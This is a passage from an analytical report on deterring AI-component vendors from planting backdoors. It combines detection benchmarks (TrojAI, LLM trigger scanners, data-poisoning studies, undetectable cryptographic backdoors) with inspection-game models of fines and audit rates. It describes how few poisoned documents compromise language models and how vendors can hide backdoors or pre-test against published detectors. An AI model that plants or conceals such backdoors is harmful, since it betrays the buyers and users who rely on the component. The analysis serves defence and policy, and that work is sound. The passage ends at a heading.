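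With those rates and half of all components tested, the smallest fine that deters backdoors in the running example is €1.09 million. An honest vendor would lose an average of about €45,000 per component to false alarms. If the buyer tested every component, it would need no fine, since no backdoor would get through.

A buyer would probably do worse than these scores suggest, because the teams tuned their detectors to each round, and a buyer will rarely have a large set of labelled models that resemble the one it has just bought. When the testers ran detectors from one image-classification round on models from another, many did much worse, although some later submissions lost less accuracy. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text.

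False alarms were also a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. A buyer has good reason to reject such a model, but the vendor has planted nothing, so a contract should separate the grounds for rejecting a model from the grounds for fining the vendor.

### Large language models

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that caught all six could still have a true sensitivity as low as 0.61 at the 95 per cent confidence level. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find because they produced a fixed response word for word. One of the four detectors, BAIT, averaged an AUC of 0.98 in its developers' tests on a larger collection of models, again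 with fixed responses.

The testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less reliably. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In a similar trial on question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. With so few language models, it is hard to know which result is more typical. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in language models an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept instead of a particular phrase.

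Microsoft's early-2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, extracts text that a model memorised in training, looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. If those rates are taken at face value and half of all components are tested, the smallest fine that would deter the vendor in the running example is €1.28 million.

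Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 21 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in twenty. At that rate, the fine needed for deterrence would rise only to €1.67 million, but an honest vendor would lose an average of about €170,000 per component from false alarms.

The scanner was less successful with the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, reconstructing a working trigger for most but not all of them. It may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and it was tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes a coding agent leak credentials is probably more like the insecure-code case than the fixed-output one, so a buyer worried about such theft shouldn't rely on the 36 out of 41 figure.

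*ToxScreen* (2026) provides a larger benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The detector has access to the weights but not the training data, and it succeeds only if it recovers the planted trigger. This standard is demanding but relevant for a buyer who has to convince a court.

Buyers can also monitor a model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers predicted misbehaviour from a model's internal activity with an AUC above 0.99, without information about the trigger. However, this check finds a backdoor only when someone uses it. If the alarm comes too late to block the harmful action, the buyer needs the larger fine derived earlier for a vendor that keeps its gain.

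### Datasets

A buyer of a dataset has no model to scan and must search the data for harmful documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests there may be few to find. The researchers trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In their tests, 250 poisoned documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They observed the same pattern when they poisoned the data for further training.

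The study measured whether the poisoning worked and did not test whether a reviewer could find the documents. It also leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for every kind of harmful behaviour.

If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 2.5 per cent chance of containing any of them. A sample of one million has a 92 per cent chance, but a reviewer must still recognise the document as poisoned. The table gives the resulting sensitivity and the smallest fine in the running example, assuming that the buyer audits every dataset, raises no false alarms and rejects a dataset as soon as it finds one poisoned document.

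| Documents sampled | Poisoned documents recognised on sight | Sensitivity | Smallest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | All | 2.5% | €39.5 million |
| 1 million | All | 92% | €0.09 million |
| 1 million | Half | 71% | €0.40 million |
| 1 million | One in ten | 22% | €3.52 million |

Because the number of poisoned documents stays roughly constant, the sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, a buyer must sample about 1.2 per cent of the dataset. For a specialised collection of 50,000 documents, that is 600, which a person could read. For a collection of 100 million, it is 1.2 million. At a minute each, one million documents would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

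Software can check every document, so it can detect poisoning even if it misses most of the poisoned documents. A filter with a 1 per cent chance of recognising each poisoned document would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 250, if its successes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because if one vendor wrote all 250 documents to the same pattern, a filter that misses one is likely to miss the others. False alarms would also create work for the buyer. If the filter wrongly flagged one clean document in 100,000, the buyer would have to examine about 1,000 clean documents to find two or three poisoned ones.

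### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In theory, some backdoors can escape every practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If a tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs, a malicious trainer can turn any model into a backdoored version that the tester can't distinguish from the original. For testers who can also see the weights and training data, the researchers proved undetectability only for particular training methods, which use randomly generated features.

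A test flags such a backdoored model no more often than a clean one, so the sensitivity s equals the false alarm rate f, and no finite fine deters the vendor. Planting a backdoor is worth (1 − as)b more than honesty whatever the fine, where a is the audit rate and b is the gain. The cryptographic definition allows a tiny difference between the two rates, but if s exceeded f by one in a billion, the fine in the running example would still have to be about €1,000 trillion.

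The theorem is a stronger warning for buyers who rent access to a model over the internet than for buyers who receive its weights. Renters are in the position of the tester who sees only outputs. Buyers with the weights can examine more than outputs, and the proof for that case doesn't cover the way developers train today's large language models. TrojAI's results also show that tests can find many backdoors planted by ordinary methods.

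*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) later questioned how widely the theorem applies, arguing that backdoors planted through training data are not cryptographic. If that is right, the theorem applies mainly to vendors who control the training process rather than to those who only supply data.

A buyer can also try to remove backdoors without finding them first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, studies this approach. Removal protects the buyer but gives it no evidence for a fine. If removal works nine times out of ten, an undetectable backdoor still earns the vendor in the running example €100,000 on average, so a vendor that can plant one for less will do so.

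Removing backdoors is also far from reliable. TrojAI scored each attempt by multiplying the share of the backdoor's effect that disappeared by the share of ordinary performance that remained. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard reproduced by Reese and colleagues scored 0.52 out of 1.

### Repeating a test

A buyer with a mediocre test might hope to improve it by testing each component several times. If every test has sensitivity s and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n tests catches a backdoor is

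1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

Three independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.6, would together catch 94 per cent of backdoors. With half of all components tested, this would lower the smallest fine from €2.33 million to €1.14 million, but the buyer would spend three times as much on testing. If each test also wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean components, the three together flag 14 per cent, which raises the smallest fine to €1.34 million.

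These gains disappear if the tests make the same mistakes. Running the same program again on the same file usually gives the same answer, and different programs that look for the same symptom tend to miss the same backdoors. Suppose that tests of one type cannot detect 30 per cent of backdoors, and that each test independently catches six out of seven of the others. One test catches 60 per cent of all backdoors, two catch 69 per cent, and adding more can never raise the total above 70 per cent. The same limit applies when several buyers run similar tests on copies of one model.

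Using tests that work in different ways is more useful than repeating the same test. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team. The benefit of combining was less consistent on the holdout models, which the testers kept back to check for overfitting.

### Vendors who respond to the test

A vendor can also lower a test's sensitivity by spending money to make its backdoor harder to find. Economists who study law enforcement call this avoidance. Penalties and audits meant to deter a vendor from planting a backdoor can instead give it a reason to hide the backdoor better.

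Suppose that hiding a backdoor costs the vendor €300,000 and reduces the sensitivity of the buyer's test from 0.6 to 0.2. The buyer tests half of all components. With a fine of €400,000, the vendor earns an average of €580,000 from an unhidden backdoor and €560,000 from a hidden one, so it doesn't hide the backdoor. With a fine of €4 million, the vendor loses an average of €500,000 from an unhidden backdoor but still earns an average of €200,000 from a hidden one.

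Under the higher fine, the vendor therefore still plants its backdoor but hides it. The buyer now catches 10 per cent of backdoors instead of 30 per cent, and the average damage from each one planted rises from €7 million to €9 million. A fine of €6 million would deter the vendor. If the law or the vendor's wealth limits the fine to €4 million, the buyer would be better off with the small fine than with a €4 million one, unless it can test more often.

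More frequent audits can backfire in the same way. With the fine at €4 million, the vendor starts hiding its backdoors once the buyer tests more than 15 per cent of components. Raising the audit rate from 14 to 40 per cent costs the buyer another €5,200 per component but reduces the share of backdoors it catches from 8.4 to 8 per cent. The buyer must test 70 per cent of components to deter the vendor, compared with a third if hiding were impossible.

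Publishing a test makes it less useful for deterrence, because a vendor can run it on its own component and deliver only what passes. Against such a vendor, even a scanner with excellent benchmark results could have a sensitivity close to zero. The buyer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests private.

Contracts can raise sensitivity by requiring vendors to disclose more. In TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round, one weight-analysis method had an AUC of 0.97 when it could subtract the weights of a reference model and 0.90 when it could not. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, access to the reference model would reduce the smallest fine from €2.78 million to €1.45 million. A buyer of a model add-on or a retrained model therefore has good reason to insist that the vendor identify the exact model it started from.

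The buyer can also penalise a vendor for concealment, such as misdescribing the original model or withholding files that the contract requires. It may be able to prove concealment without finding a backdoor. In the example with a €4 million fine and half of all components tested, a hidden backdoor earns the vendor €200,000. A 20 per cent risk of a separate €1 million penalty for hiding it would eliminate that profit.

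## How often to test, and whether the buyer can keep to it

The calculations so far assume that the buyer picks an audit rate and keeps to it. A buyer who can't commit may stop testing once vendors seem honest, and a vendor that expects this has less to fear. We therefore have to work out both sides' choices together to find how often the buyer will test.

### The game between one buyer and one vendor

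A vendor decides whether to plant a backdoor in a component, and the buyer decides whether to test it without knowing what the vendor did. The table shows each side's average result in the running example, in millions of euros, if the fine goes to the state.

| | Buyer tests | Buyer doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor plants a backdoor | Vendor −2, buyer −4.02 | Vendor +1, buyer −10 |
| Vendor delivers a clean component | Vendor 0, buyer −0.02 | Vendor 0, buyer 0 |

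When the buyer tests a backdoored component, it loses €4.02 million on average, because it pays for the test and still suffers €10 million of damage in four cases out of ten.

Both sides choose at random in equilibrium. Each side's probabilities must make the other's two choices equally good, because otherwise the other would always pick the better one.

The vendor's two choices are equally good at the lowest audit rate that meets the deterrence condition:

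a* = b/(s(b + F)).

In the running example this is one third.

A test costs the buyer c. If the vendor plants a backdoor with probability q, the test finds one with probability qs and saves the damage D. The buyer may also receive some share φ of the fine. The test pays for itself when qs(D + φF) equals c, which gives

q* = c/(s(D + φF)).

If the buyer receives none of the fine, q* is 0.33 per cent, or one component in 300.

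How often the buyer tests depends on the vendor's gain from a backdoor and the fine it faces, while how often the vendor plants one depends on the buyer's testing cost and the damage the buyer would suffer.

Out of 1,000 components, the buyer tests about 333, at a cost of €6.7 million. The vendor plants 3.3 backdoors, the buyer finds a fifth of them, and the rest do €26.7 million of damage. Testing and damage together cost the buyer an average of €33,300 per component. When the state keeps the fine, this average equals c/s, however much damage a single backdoor does. If each backdoor did twice as much damage, testing would be worthwhile with half as many backdoors, so the vendor would plant half as many.

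Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey uses of such games in arms control, auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### What commitment is worth

If the buyer can commit to testing 34 per cent of components, a vendor that plants a backdoor loses €20,000 on average, so it delivers clean components. The buyer then spends an average of €6,800 per component on tests and suffers no damage. At a rate just above one third, the buyer's loss is about €6,700, a fifth of its loss without commitment.

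The buyer runs almost the same number of tests whether or not it can commit to a testing rate. A buyer that can't commit will keep testing a third of components only if it finds a backdoor now and then, whereas one that can commit tests even though it expects to find nothing, and the vendor knows this.

Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In the 1995 version of their survey, Avenhaus and his co-authors describe an inspector who becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the inspection procedures in advance will comply. But false alarms raise the testing rate the buyer must commit to. In the running example, if the test wrongly flags 5 per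 cent of clean components, the buyer has to test about 36 per cent of all components.

Committing to a testing rate helps the buyer more when the fine, F, is larger. If the state keeps the fine, the buyer's loss without commitment is (b + F)/b times the loss with commitment. When b is €1 million, this ratio is 5 at a fine of €4 million and 20 at a fine of €19 million.

### Why a fixed number of tests can fail

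A buyer might try to commit by setting aside a fixed number of tests. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalises a classic game by Dresher in which an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of occasions. When the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but nothing deters it once they have run out.

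Suppose a vendor delivers two components, one after the other, and the buyer has paid for one test. The buyer tests the first component with probability x, and the vendor sees whether it does. A backdoor in the first component is then worth €(1 − 3x) million to the vendor on average. If the vendor waits instead, there is a probability x that the buyer uses up its test on the first component, and the vendor can then safely earn €1 million by backdooring the second. If the test is still unused, the vendor leaves the second component clean. Waiting is therefore worth €x million on average.

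The buyer does best by setting x to one quarter, which makes both plans worth €250,000 to the vendor. Any other value makes one plan worth more. So the vendor profits even though the buyer tests half of all components, well above the one third that should be enough to deter it.

The buyer can prevent this by making a separate random choice for each component. At a rate of 50 per cent, it will sometimes test both and sometimes neither, and its average cost stays the same. But the vendor can never be sure that a component will go untested, and it loses an average of €500,000 on each backdoor. The buyer could also solve the problem by keeping secret which components it has tested, if it can manage that.

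### Tsebelis's claim about fines

The audit rate a* falls as the fine rises, but q* doesn't depend on the fine when the state keeps the money. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this result widely known with a game between drivers and police. If a legislature raises the penalty for speeding, drivers may slow down at first. The police then have less reason to patrol, so they do it less, and drivers speed up again. In the new equilibrium, drivers speed as often as before and the police enforce the limit less often.

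Tsebelis accused economists such as Becker of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", meaning that they treated the chance of punishment like the chance of rain, when the police choose how often to enforce the law. He also applied the argument to regulated industries, and concluded that higher fines don't change how firms behave in equilibrium.

The table shows the effect in the running example. The last two columns give the buyer's average loss per component.

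| Fine | Buyer tests | Vendor plants, no commitment | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 83% | 0.33% | €33,300 | €16,700 |
| €4 million | 33% | 0.33% | €33,300 | €6,700 |
| €9 million | 17% | 0.33% | €33,300 | €3,300 |
| €19 million | 8% | 0.33% | €33,300 | €1,700 |

Becker's advice to raise fines and cut audits therefore saves money only if the buyer can commit to a testing rate. Without that commitment, raising the fine from €4 million to €19 million still saves €5,000 per component on tests, but it adds €5,000 in damage from undetected backdoors.

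The result holds only if the fine is large enough to deter a vendor when the buyer tests every component. At a fine of €500,000, a backdoor is profitable even under full testing, so the vendor plants one in every component. Raising the fine to €1 million cuts this to one component in 300. Tsebelis identified the same threshold for economic sanctions between countries, where the target country always misbehaves if the penalty is smaller than the benefit of misbehaving.

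Tsebelis found that rewards for obeying the law, like penalties for breaking it, reduce enforcement and leave the number of offences unchanged. He argued that reducing offences requires changing the enforcer's payoffs. In the running example, halving the cost of a test halves the share of backdoored components, to 0.17 per cent, and halves the buyer's loss.

Tsebelis admitted that the empirical support for his argument was indirect. Nagin reviewed studies of crime for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1978 and found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter. Tsebelis counted this in his favour, but we would also expect unclear evidence if penalties do deter and the effect is hard to measure.

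### Objections to the claim

Tsebelis considered police who choose their patrol rate first and let the public respond. He wrote that if they patrol more than the equilibrium rate, the public will stop offending and the police will then want to patrol less. That is true, but they may have already committed to the higher rate. His conclusion assumes that an enforcer can't keep to a rate once people obey.

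The claim also depends on who receives the fine. If the buyer in the running example receives all of it, planting falls to 0.24 per cent and the buyer's loss falls to €23,800. Raising the fine to €19 million then reduces planting to 0.11 per cent and the loss to €11,500, even though the buyer tests less. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) makes a related objection using tax evasion, where the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

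A buyer is unlikely to receive the whole fine as defined here, because the fine includes the vendor's lost contracts and damaged reputation. A buyer who collects fines also has a reason to accuse vendors falsely. If the buyer received the whole fine and it exceeded about €6.7 million, the buyer would profit, on average, from testing a backdoored component.

Vendors may also differ in how much they can gain. Suppose one vendor in a hundred could earn €10 million from a backdoor, the others could earn €1 million, and all sell equally often. At a fine of €4 million, the high-gain vendors plant backdoors even if the buyer tests everything. One component in a hundred then has a backdoor, which is more than enough to make testing worthwhile, so the buyer tests everything. At a fine of €7 million, full testing would make a backdoor unprofitable for the high-gain vendors too. They plant one only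 a third of the time, and the share of backdoored components falls from 1 to 0.33 per cent.

Above that point, a higher fine again only reduces testing. Differences between vendors therefore weaken Tsebelis's claim only when the fine is too small to deter some of them at any audit rate. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, got the same result as in his original game from a model where neither side knows the other's payoffs exactly, and from another where each side has more than two options. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds his game using findings mainly from British studies, concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending after all, but less reliably than rewarding people who obey the law.

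### Laboratory tests

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the claim with 196 participants in a Leipzig laboratory. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The researchers then divided them into potential thieves and inspectors, and formed new random groups of two thieves and two inspectors in each of 30 rounds. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one assigned person and earned 10 points for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one.

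As in the version of our game where the state keeps the fine, the inspector's reward didn't depend on the size of the penalty. In equilibrium, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left thefts at 50 per cent. Inspections fell by less than predicted and stayed above 20 per cent, while thefts fell below 50 per cent. The penalty had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection.

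Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people don't reason as strategically as the theory requires. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that participants in the experiment learned slowly. They played only 15 rounds at each penalty, and thefts might have risen again with more rounds.

It is hard to say how quickly a real buyer would adjust. A company that sets its testing budget once a year might keep testing for months after backdoors become rare. This delay would act as a weak commitment to testing, and a higher fine would deter vendors until the buyer cut back.

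Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for keeping it. Standard theory predicts that, in their game, fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. They found that fines did deter violations.

Those predictions differ from Tsebelis's, but both follow from our game if the buyer keeps the fine and pays the bonus. A buyer who has to pay a bonus after every clean test will be less willing to test. In the running example, if the state keeps the fine, a €10,000 bonus for each component that passes a test would raise the planting rate from 0.33 to 0.50 per cent. A buyer who can't commit should be wary of rewarding vendors for passing tests. If someone else paid the bonus, the planting rate would not change, as Tsebelis found.

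### A field experiment with announced audits

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In 283 villages chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency would audit their project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and the agency carried out the audits as promised. Auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings. Prosecutions were possible but rare, so public shame was the more important penalty.

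To measure theft, Olken compared each village's reported spending with an independent estimate of what the road cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to see how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. On average, about 24 per cent of spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points. In the working-paper version, Olken judged this more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

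Almost 20 per cent of spending was still missing in villages that were certain to face an audit. Olken suggests this was because the auditors' reports mostly described faults in procedure and seldom contained evidence that could prove theft. In our terms, the audit rate was close to one, but the chance of proving an offence was low and the penalty was mild. A buyer that tests every component may have the same problem if its tests raise suspicions it can't prove.

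Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one form of corruption with another. The experiment compared a 4 per cent chance of an audit with near certainty, so we can't infer from it how well an intermediate rate, such as one third, would work.

### Deception in a market for AI models

The game by Li and colleagues is closer to the situation of a buyer of AI components, although its sellers misrepresent quality and don't plant backdoors. A seller publishes a list of models, each with a price and a claimed quality, and the buyer orders one. The seller then decides which model to deliver, and the buyer decides whether to check it before paying. Neither sees the other's choice, so the buyer can't commit to checking.

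To check a model, the buyer pays to collect test examples, runs the model on them and accepts it if it gets enough of them right. Luck plays a part, so a good model sometimes fails and a poor one sometimes passes. Li and colleagues show that a seller who cheats will always deliver the cheapest model on the list. The outcome then depends on the check:

- If a check costs more than the buyer could save by catching a cheat, the buyer never checks and the seller always cheats.
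- If a check is affordable but too inaccurate to make honesty pay, the seller still always cheats and the buyer rejects the model.
- If a check is both affordable and accurate enough, the seller cheats some of the time and the buyer checks some of the time.

A check can be useless even if it is very cheap. Suppose the better of two models costs 10 and is worth 1,000 to the buyer, while the worse one costs 9 and is worth 11. If the buyer orders the better model and receives the worse one, it still gains by accepting it, since 11 is more than 10. The buyer therefore has no reason to pay even a tiny amount for a check, which Li and colleagues call an "empty threat", because the result wouldn't change its decision. The seller knows this and always delivers the worse model, so the buyer orders the worse one.

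We can compare their game with ours using their simulated market, which offers five image classifiers with accuracies from 85.9 to 95.3 per cent. The second-cheapest costs the seller 200 to supply and sells for 220. The cheapest costs 100 to supply and is worth 120 to the buyer. A check costs 5. If the check were perfect, their formulas imply that the seller would cheat 5 per cent of the time and the buyer would check 83 per cent of the time.

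The buyer has to check so often because the punishment is weak. A successful cheat saves the seller 100, while a seller who is caught loses only the profit of 20 on an honest sale. With that lost profit as the fine, our formula for a* gives the same 83 per cent. An additional fine of 380, paid to the state, would reduce checking to 20 per cent but leave cheating unchanged at 5 per cent, as in Tsebelis's game.

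Li and colleagues find that more test examples and cheaper checks make the buyer better off. When checks are free, about 300 examples bring the buyer's payoff close to what it would be if the buyer knew the true quality. The seller benefits too, because a buyer who fears deception won't pay as much. An honest vendor of AI components may also gain by making its products easier to test.

The comparison with backdoors has limits. Testing a model on more ordinary examples reveals low quality but barely helps to detect a backdoor. The buyer in this market can lose only the amount it overpays, whereas a backdoor can do damage far beyond the component's price.

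### Making an audit rate binding

Once vendors are honest, a buyer in the running example can save about €6,700 per component by quietly stopping its tests. When vendors notice, the game returns to the equilibrium without commitment, and the buyer loses about €26,700 more per component than if it had kept its promise. If vendors take 400 components to notice, the losses on the next 100 cancel out the savings. This gives a buyer who expects to keep buying for years some reason to keep testing, but a buyer who is about to change suppliers, or a manager who is about to change jobs, may not care about the later losses.

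If the buyer promises a minimum audit rate in its contract with the vendor, the vendor has no reason to enforce it. A dishonest vendor prefers fewer tests, and so does an honest one, because tests can cause delays and false alarms. The promise makes more sense when made to someone who would suffer from a missed backdoor, such as the buyer's customers or its insurer. If the buyer owes an insurer more than €20,000 for every promised test it skips, testing is cheaper than skipping. If the insurer notices only half of the skipped tests, the penalty has to exceed €40,000.

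The buyer can also remove its temptation to skip tests by paying an outside tester in advance. Suppose it expects 1,000 components and pays a tester €6.8 million, with no refund, to examine 34 per cent of them at random. Skipping a test then saves the buyer nothing. But the tester now saves money by skipping tests, and a vendor might bribe it. Olken raises the same worry about government auditors, who may themselves be corrupt.

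The buyer can check on the tester by slipping in components that it has backdoored itself. A tester whose methods have a sensitivity of 0.6 should flag about 30 of 50 such components, but if it skips half its work, it will flag about 15. The planted components have to look like real deliveries, or the tester will examine them carefully and neglect the rest.

The buyer also has to show that it chooses components at the promised rate and doesn't spare its favourite vendors. It can number each component on delivery and announce in advance a rule that uses this number and the result of a later public lottery to decide whether to test the component. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and see which components the buyer should have tested. The lottery must take place after delivery, because a vendor that knew the result would plant backdoors only in components that won't be tested. A published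 draw doesn't prove that the tests took place, so the tester still has to keep records that an insurer or another outsider can inspect. The buyer can publish the draw without revealing its test methods.

Drawing lots is also cheaper than following a fixed rule. If the buyer tests every third component, the vendor plants backdoors in the others. A predictable rule deters the vendor only if the buyer tests every component, and that costs €20,000 per component, compared with about €6,700 for random tests.

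Economic theory about loans and insurance uses the same reasoning, under the name costly state verification. A borrower knows its own income, but the lender has to pay for an audit to learn it. Suppose a borrower can save €100,000 by falsely reporting a bad year and would lose €400,000 if an audit exposed the lie. If audits always reveal the truth, the lender can deter the lie by auditing one in five reports of a bad year, chosen at random, at a fifth of the cost of auditing them all. Like the buyer, the lender has to commit to auditing, because once borrowers report truthfully, it learns nothing new from an audit.

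A lender doesn't need to audit borrowers who report a good year, since no borrower gains by falsely reporting one. A buyer of AI components can't use vendors' reports to decide which ones to audit, because every vendor will say that its product is clean. But the buyer can ask questions that vendors will answer differently, such as where the training data came from, and test more often when a vendor refuses to answer.

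This is a reason to commit to a minimum audit rate rather than an exact one. A buyer who learns that an intruder has broken into a vendor's servers should be free to test everything that vendor delivers. In the running example, the buyer could promise to test at least 34 per cent of each vendor's components and reserve the right to test more without notice.

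## Dividing a test budget among kinds of backdoor

We have assumed so far that the buyer has a single test that works equally well on every backdoor. Most real tests work well on only some kinds, so the buyer has to decide which tests to run as well as how often. A vendor that can guess which tests the buyer will run will plant a kind of backdoor the buyer isn't testing for.

Chip buyers have the same problem with Trojans, and game theorists have modelled it as a game. The manufacturer picks one kind of Trojan to insert, the buyer picks the kinds to test for, and neither sees the other's choice. Most of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

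### Four kinds of Trojan and two tests

Saad and colleagues worked through an example with four kinds of Trojan, which do damage of 1, 2, 4 and 12 if the buyer misses them. The buyer can test each chip for two of the four. Testing for a kind always detects it if it is present, and a manufacturer who is caught pays the buyer a fine of 8. The researchers had no data on real Trojans and chose the numbers for illustration.

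If the buyer always tested for the two worst kinds, the manufacturer would insert the kind that does damage of 2 and never be caught. So the buyer has to randomise. Suppose it tests for kind i with probability pᵢ, and that kind does damage Vᵢ. When the manufacturer inserts it, the buyer's average result is

pᵢF − (1 − pᵢ)Vᵢ.

In equilibrium this has the same value, v, for all four kinds, because otherwise the manufacturer would insert only the kinds that are worst for the buyer. Rearranging gives

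pᵢ = (v + Vᵢ)/(F + Vᵢ).

The four probabilities must add up to 2, since the buyer runs two tests per chip. With F = 8, that gives v = 2.19, which matches the value Saad and colleagues report. The buyer gains overall because the fines outweigh the damage. The table gives both sides' probabilities, calculated from these equations.

| Damage if missed | Buyer tests for it | Manufacturer inserts it |
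|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 32% |
| 2 | 42% | 29% |
| 4 | 52% | 24% |
| 12 | 71% | 15% |

The worst kind does twelve times as much damage as the mildest, but the buyer tests for it only twice as often. The gap in testing is smaller because the fine is the same for every kind. One way to achieve these testing rates is to test for the first and fourth kinds together on 35 per cent of chips, the second and third on 29 per cent, the third and fourth on 23 per cent, and the second and fourth on 13 per cent.

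At a lower fine, the buyer's average result falls to zero. Saad and colleagues put this break-even fine at about 3, and the equations above give 3.08. Their manufacturer has to insert a Trojan, so it keeps doing so at fines above this level even though it loses. A manufacturer that could deliver a clean chip without a loss would do that instead.

The break-even fine is therefore also the fine that deters such a manufacturer. With v = 0, the formula becomes pᵢ = Vᵢ/(F + Vᵢ), which is the earlier deterrence condition, p ≥ b/(b + F), applied to each kind separately. The buyer has to meet this condition for every kind at once from one budget. If each test found only 60 per cent of the Trojans it was designed to detect, the fine needed would rise from 3.08 to about 8.5.

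### Players who misjudge probabilities

Prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, holds that people give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones. Saad and colleagues added this to their game using a standard formula, in which a parameter α measures how accurately a player weighs probabilities. A player with α = 1 weighs them without distortion, while a player with α = 0.5 treats a 1 per cent chance like 12 per cent and a 90 per cent chance like 72 per cent.

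When both sides had α = 0.5, the buyer's average result fell by 30 per cent, from 2.19 to 1.54, and the break-even fine rose from about 3 to 4. The buyer concentrated on the most damaging Trojans, testing for the two worst together on 55 per cent of chips, and the manufacturer shifted towards the two mildest. When the buyer's distortion was much stronger (α = 0.1), the average result fell by about 76 per cent. When the manufacturer's distortion was stronger than the buyer's, the manufacturer kept inserting the worst kind and the buyer caught it every time.

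In contrast, Nan and Brahma used a similar model in *Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types Under Cognitive Biases* and found that the buyer did better and the manufacturer worse when both were more biased. But they calculated each side's result using that side's own distorted probabilities, so a biased buyer may only believe that it is doing better. Neither finding is based on observations of real buyers or manufacturers.

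A buyer can avoid much of its own bias in judging probabilities by letting software calculate the test probabilities and randomly choose which tests to run. In Saad and colleagues' simulations, a manufacturer never gained from misjudging probabilities when the buyer judged them accurately. A buyer who suspects that vendors misjudge small risks therefore doesn't need a different testing plan, though it may want the option of a larger fine.

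### The budget at which planting stops

Brahma, Njilla and Nan, in *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations*, let the manufacturer deliver a clean chip and gave each test a price. The buyer gets a benefit B from a clean chip. Since the game is zero-sum, a manufacturer that delivers one loses B. It therefore prefers to deliver a clean chip only if inserting a Trojan would leave the buyer at least as well off:

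pᵢF − (1 − pᵢ)Vᵢ ≥ B,

which gives

pᵢ ≥ (B + Vᵢ)/(F + Vᵢ).

If testing for kind i costs cᵢ, the buyer needs a budget per chip equal to the sum of cᵢ(B + Vᵢ)/(F + Vᵢ) over all kinds. At exactly that budget, the manufacturer is indifferent between inserting a backdoor and inserting nothing. With a larger budget, the manufacturer inserts nothing. If the fine F is smaller than B, the required testing probabilities exceed one and no budget is large enough.

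In the paper's example, a clean chip is worth 80, two kinds of Trojan do damage of 20 and 40, the fine is 150, and each test costs 30. The buyer has to test for the first kind with probability 100/170 = 0.588 and for the second with probability 120/190 = 0.632. This requires a budget of 36.6 per chip, or about 1.2 tests.

Brahma and colleagues also solved the game for a budget of 35, which is 4 per cent too small to deter the manufacturer. The manufacturer then puts a Trojan in every chip. The buyer's average result falls only from 80 to about 75, because the buyer catches more than half of the Trojans and collects a fine of 150 for each. If the state kept the fines and both sides behaved the same way, the buyer would lose about 12 per chip. A buyer who uses this model to justify a slightly smaller budget is therefore counting on fines it may never receive.

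### Saboteurs and profit-seekers

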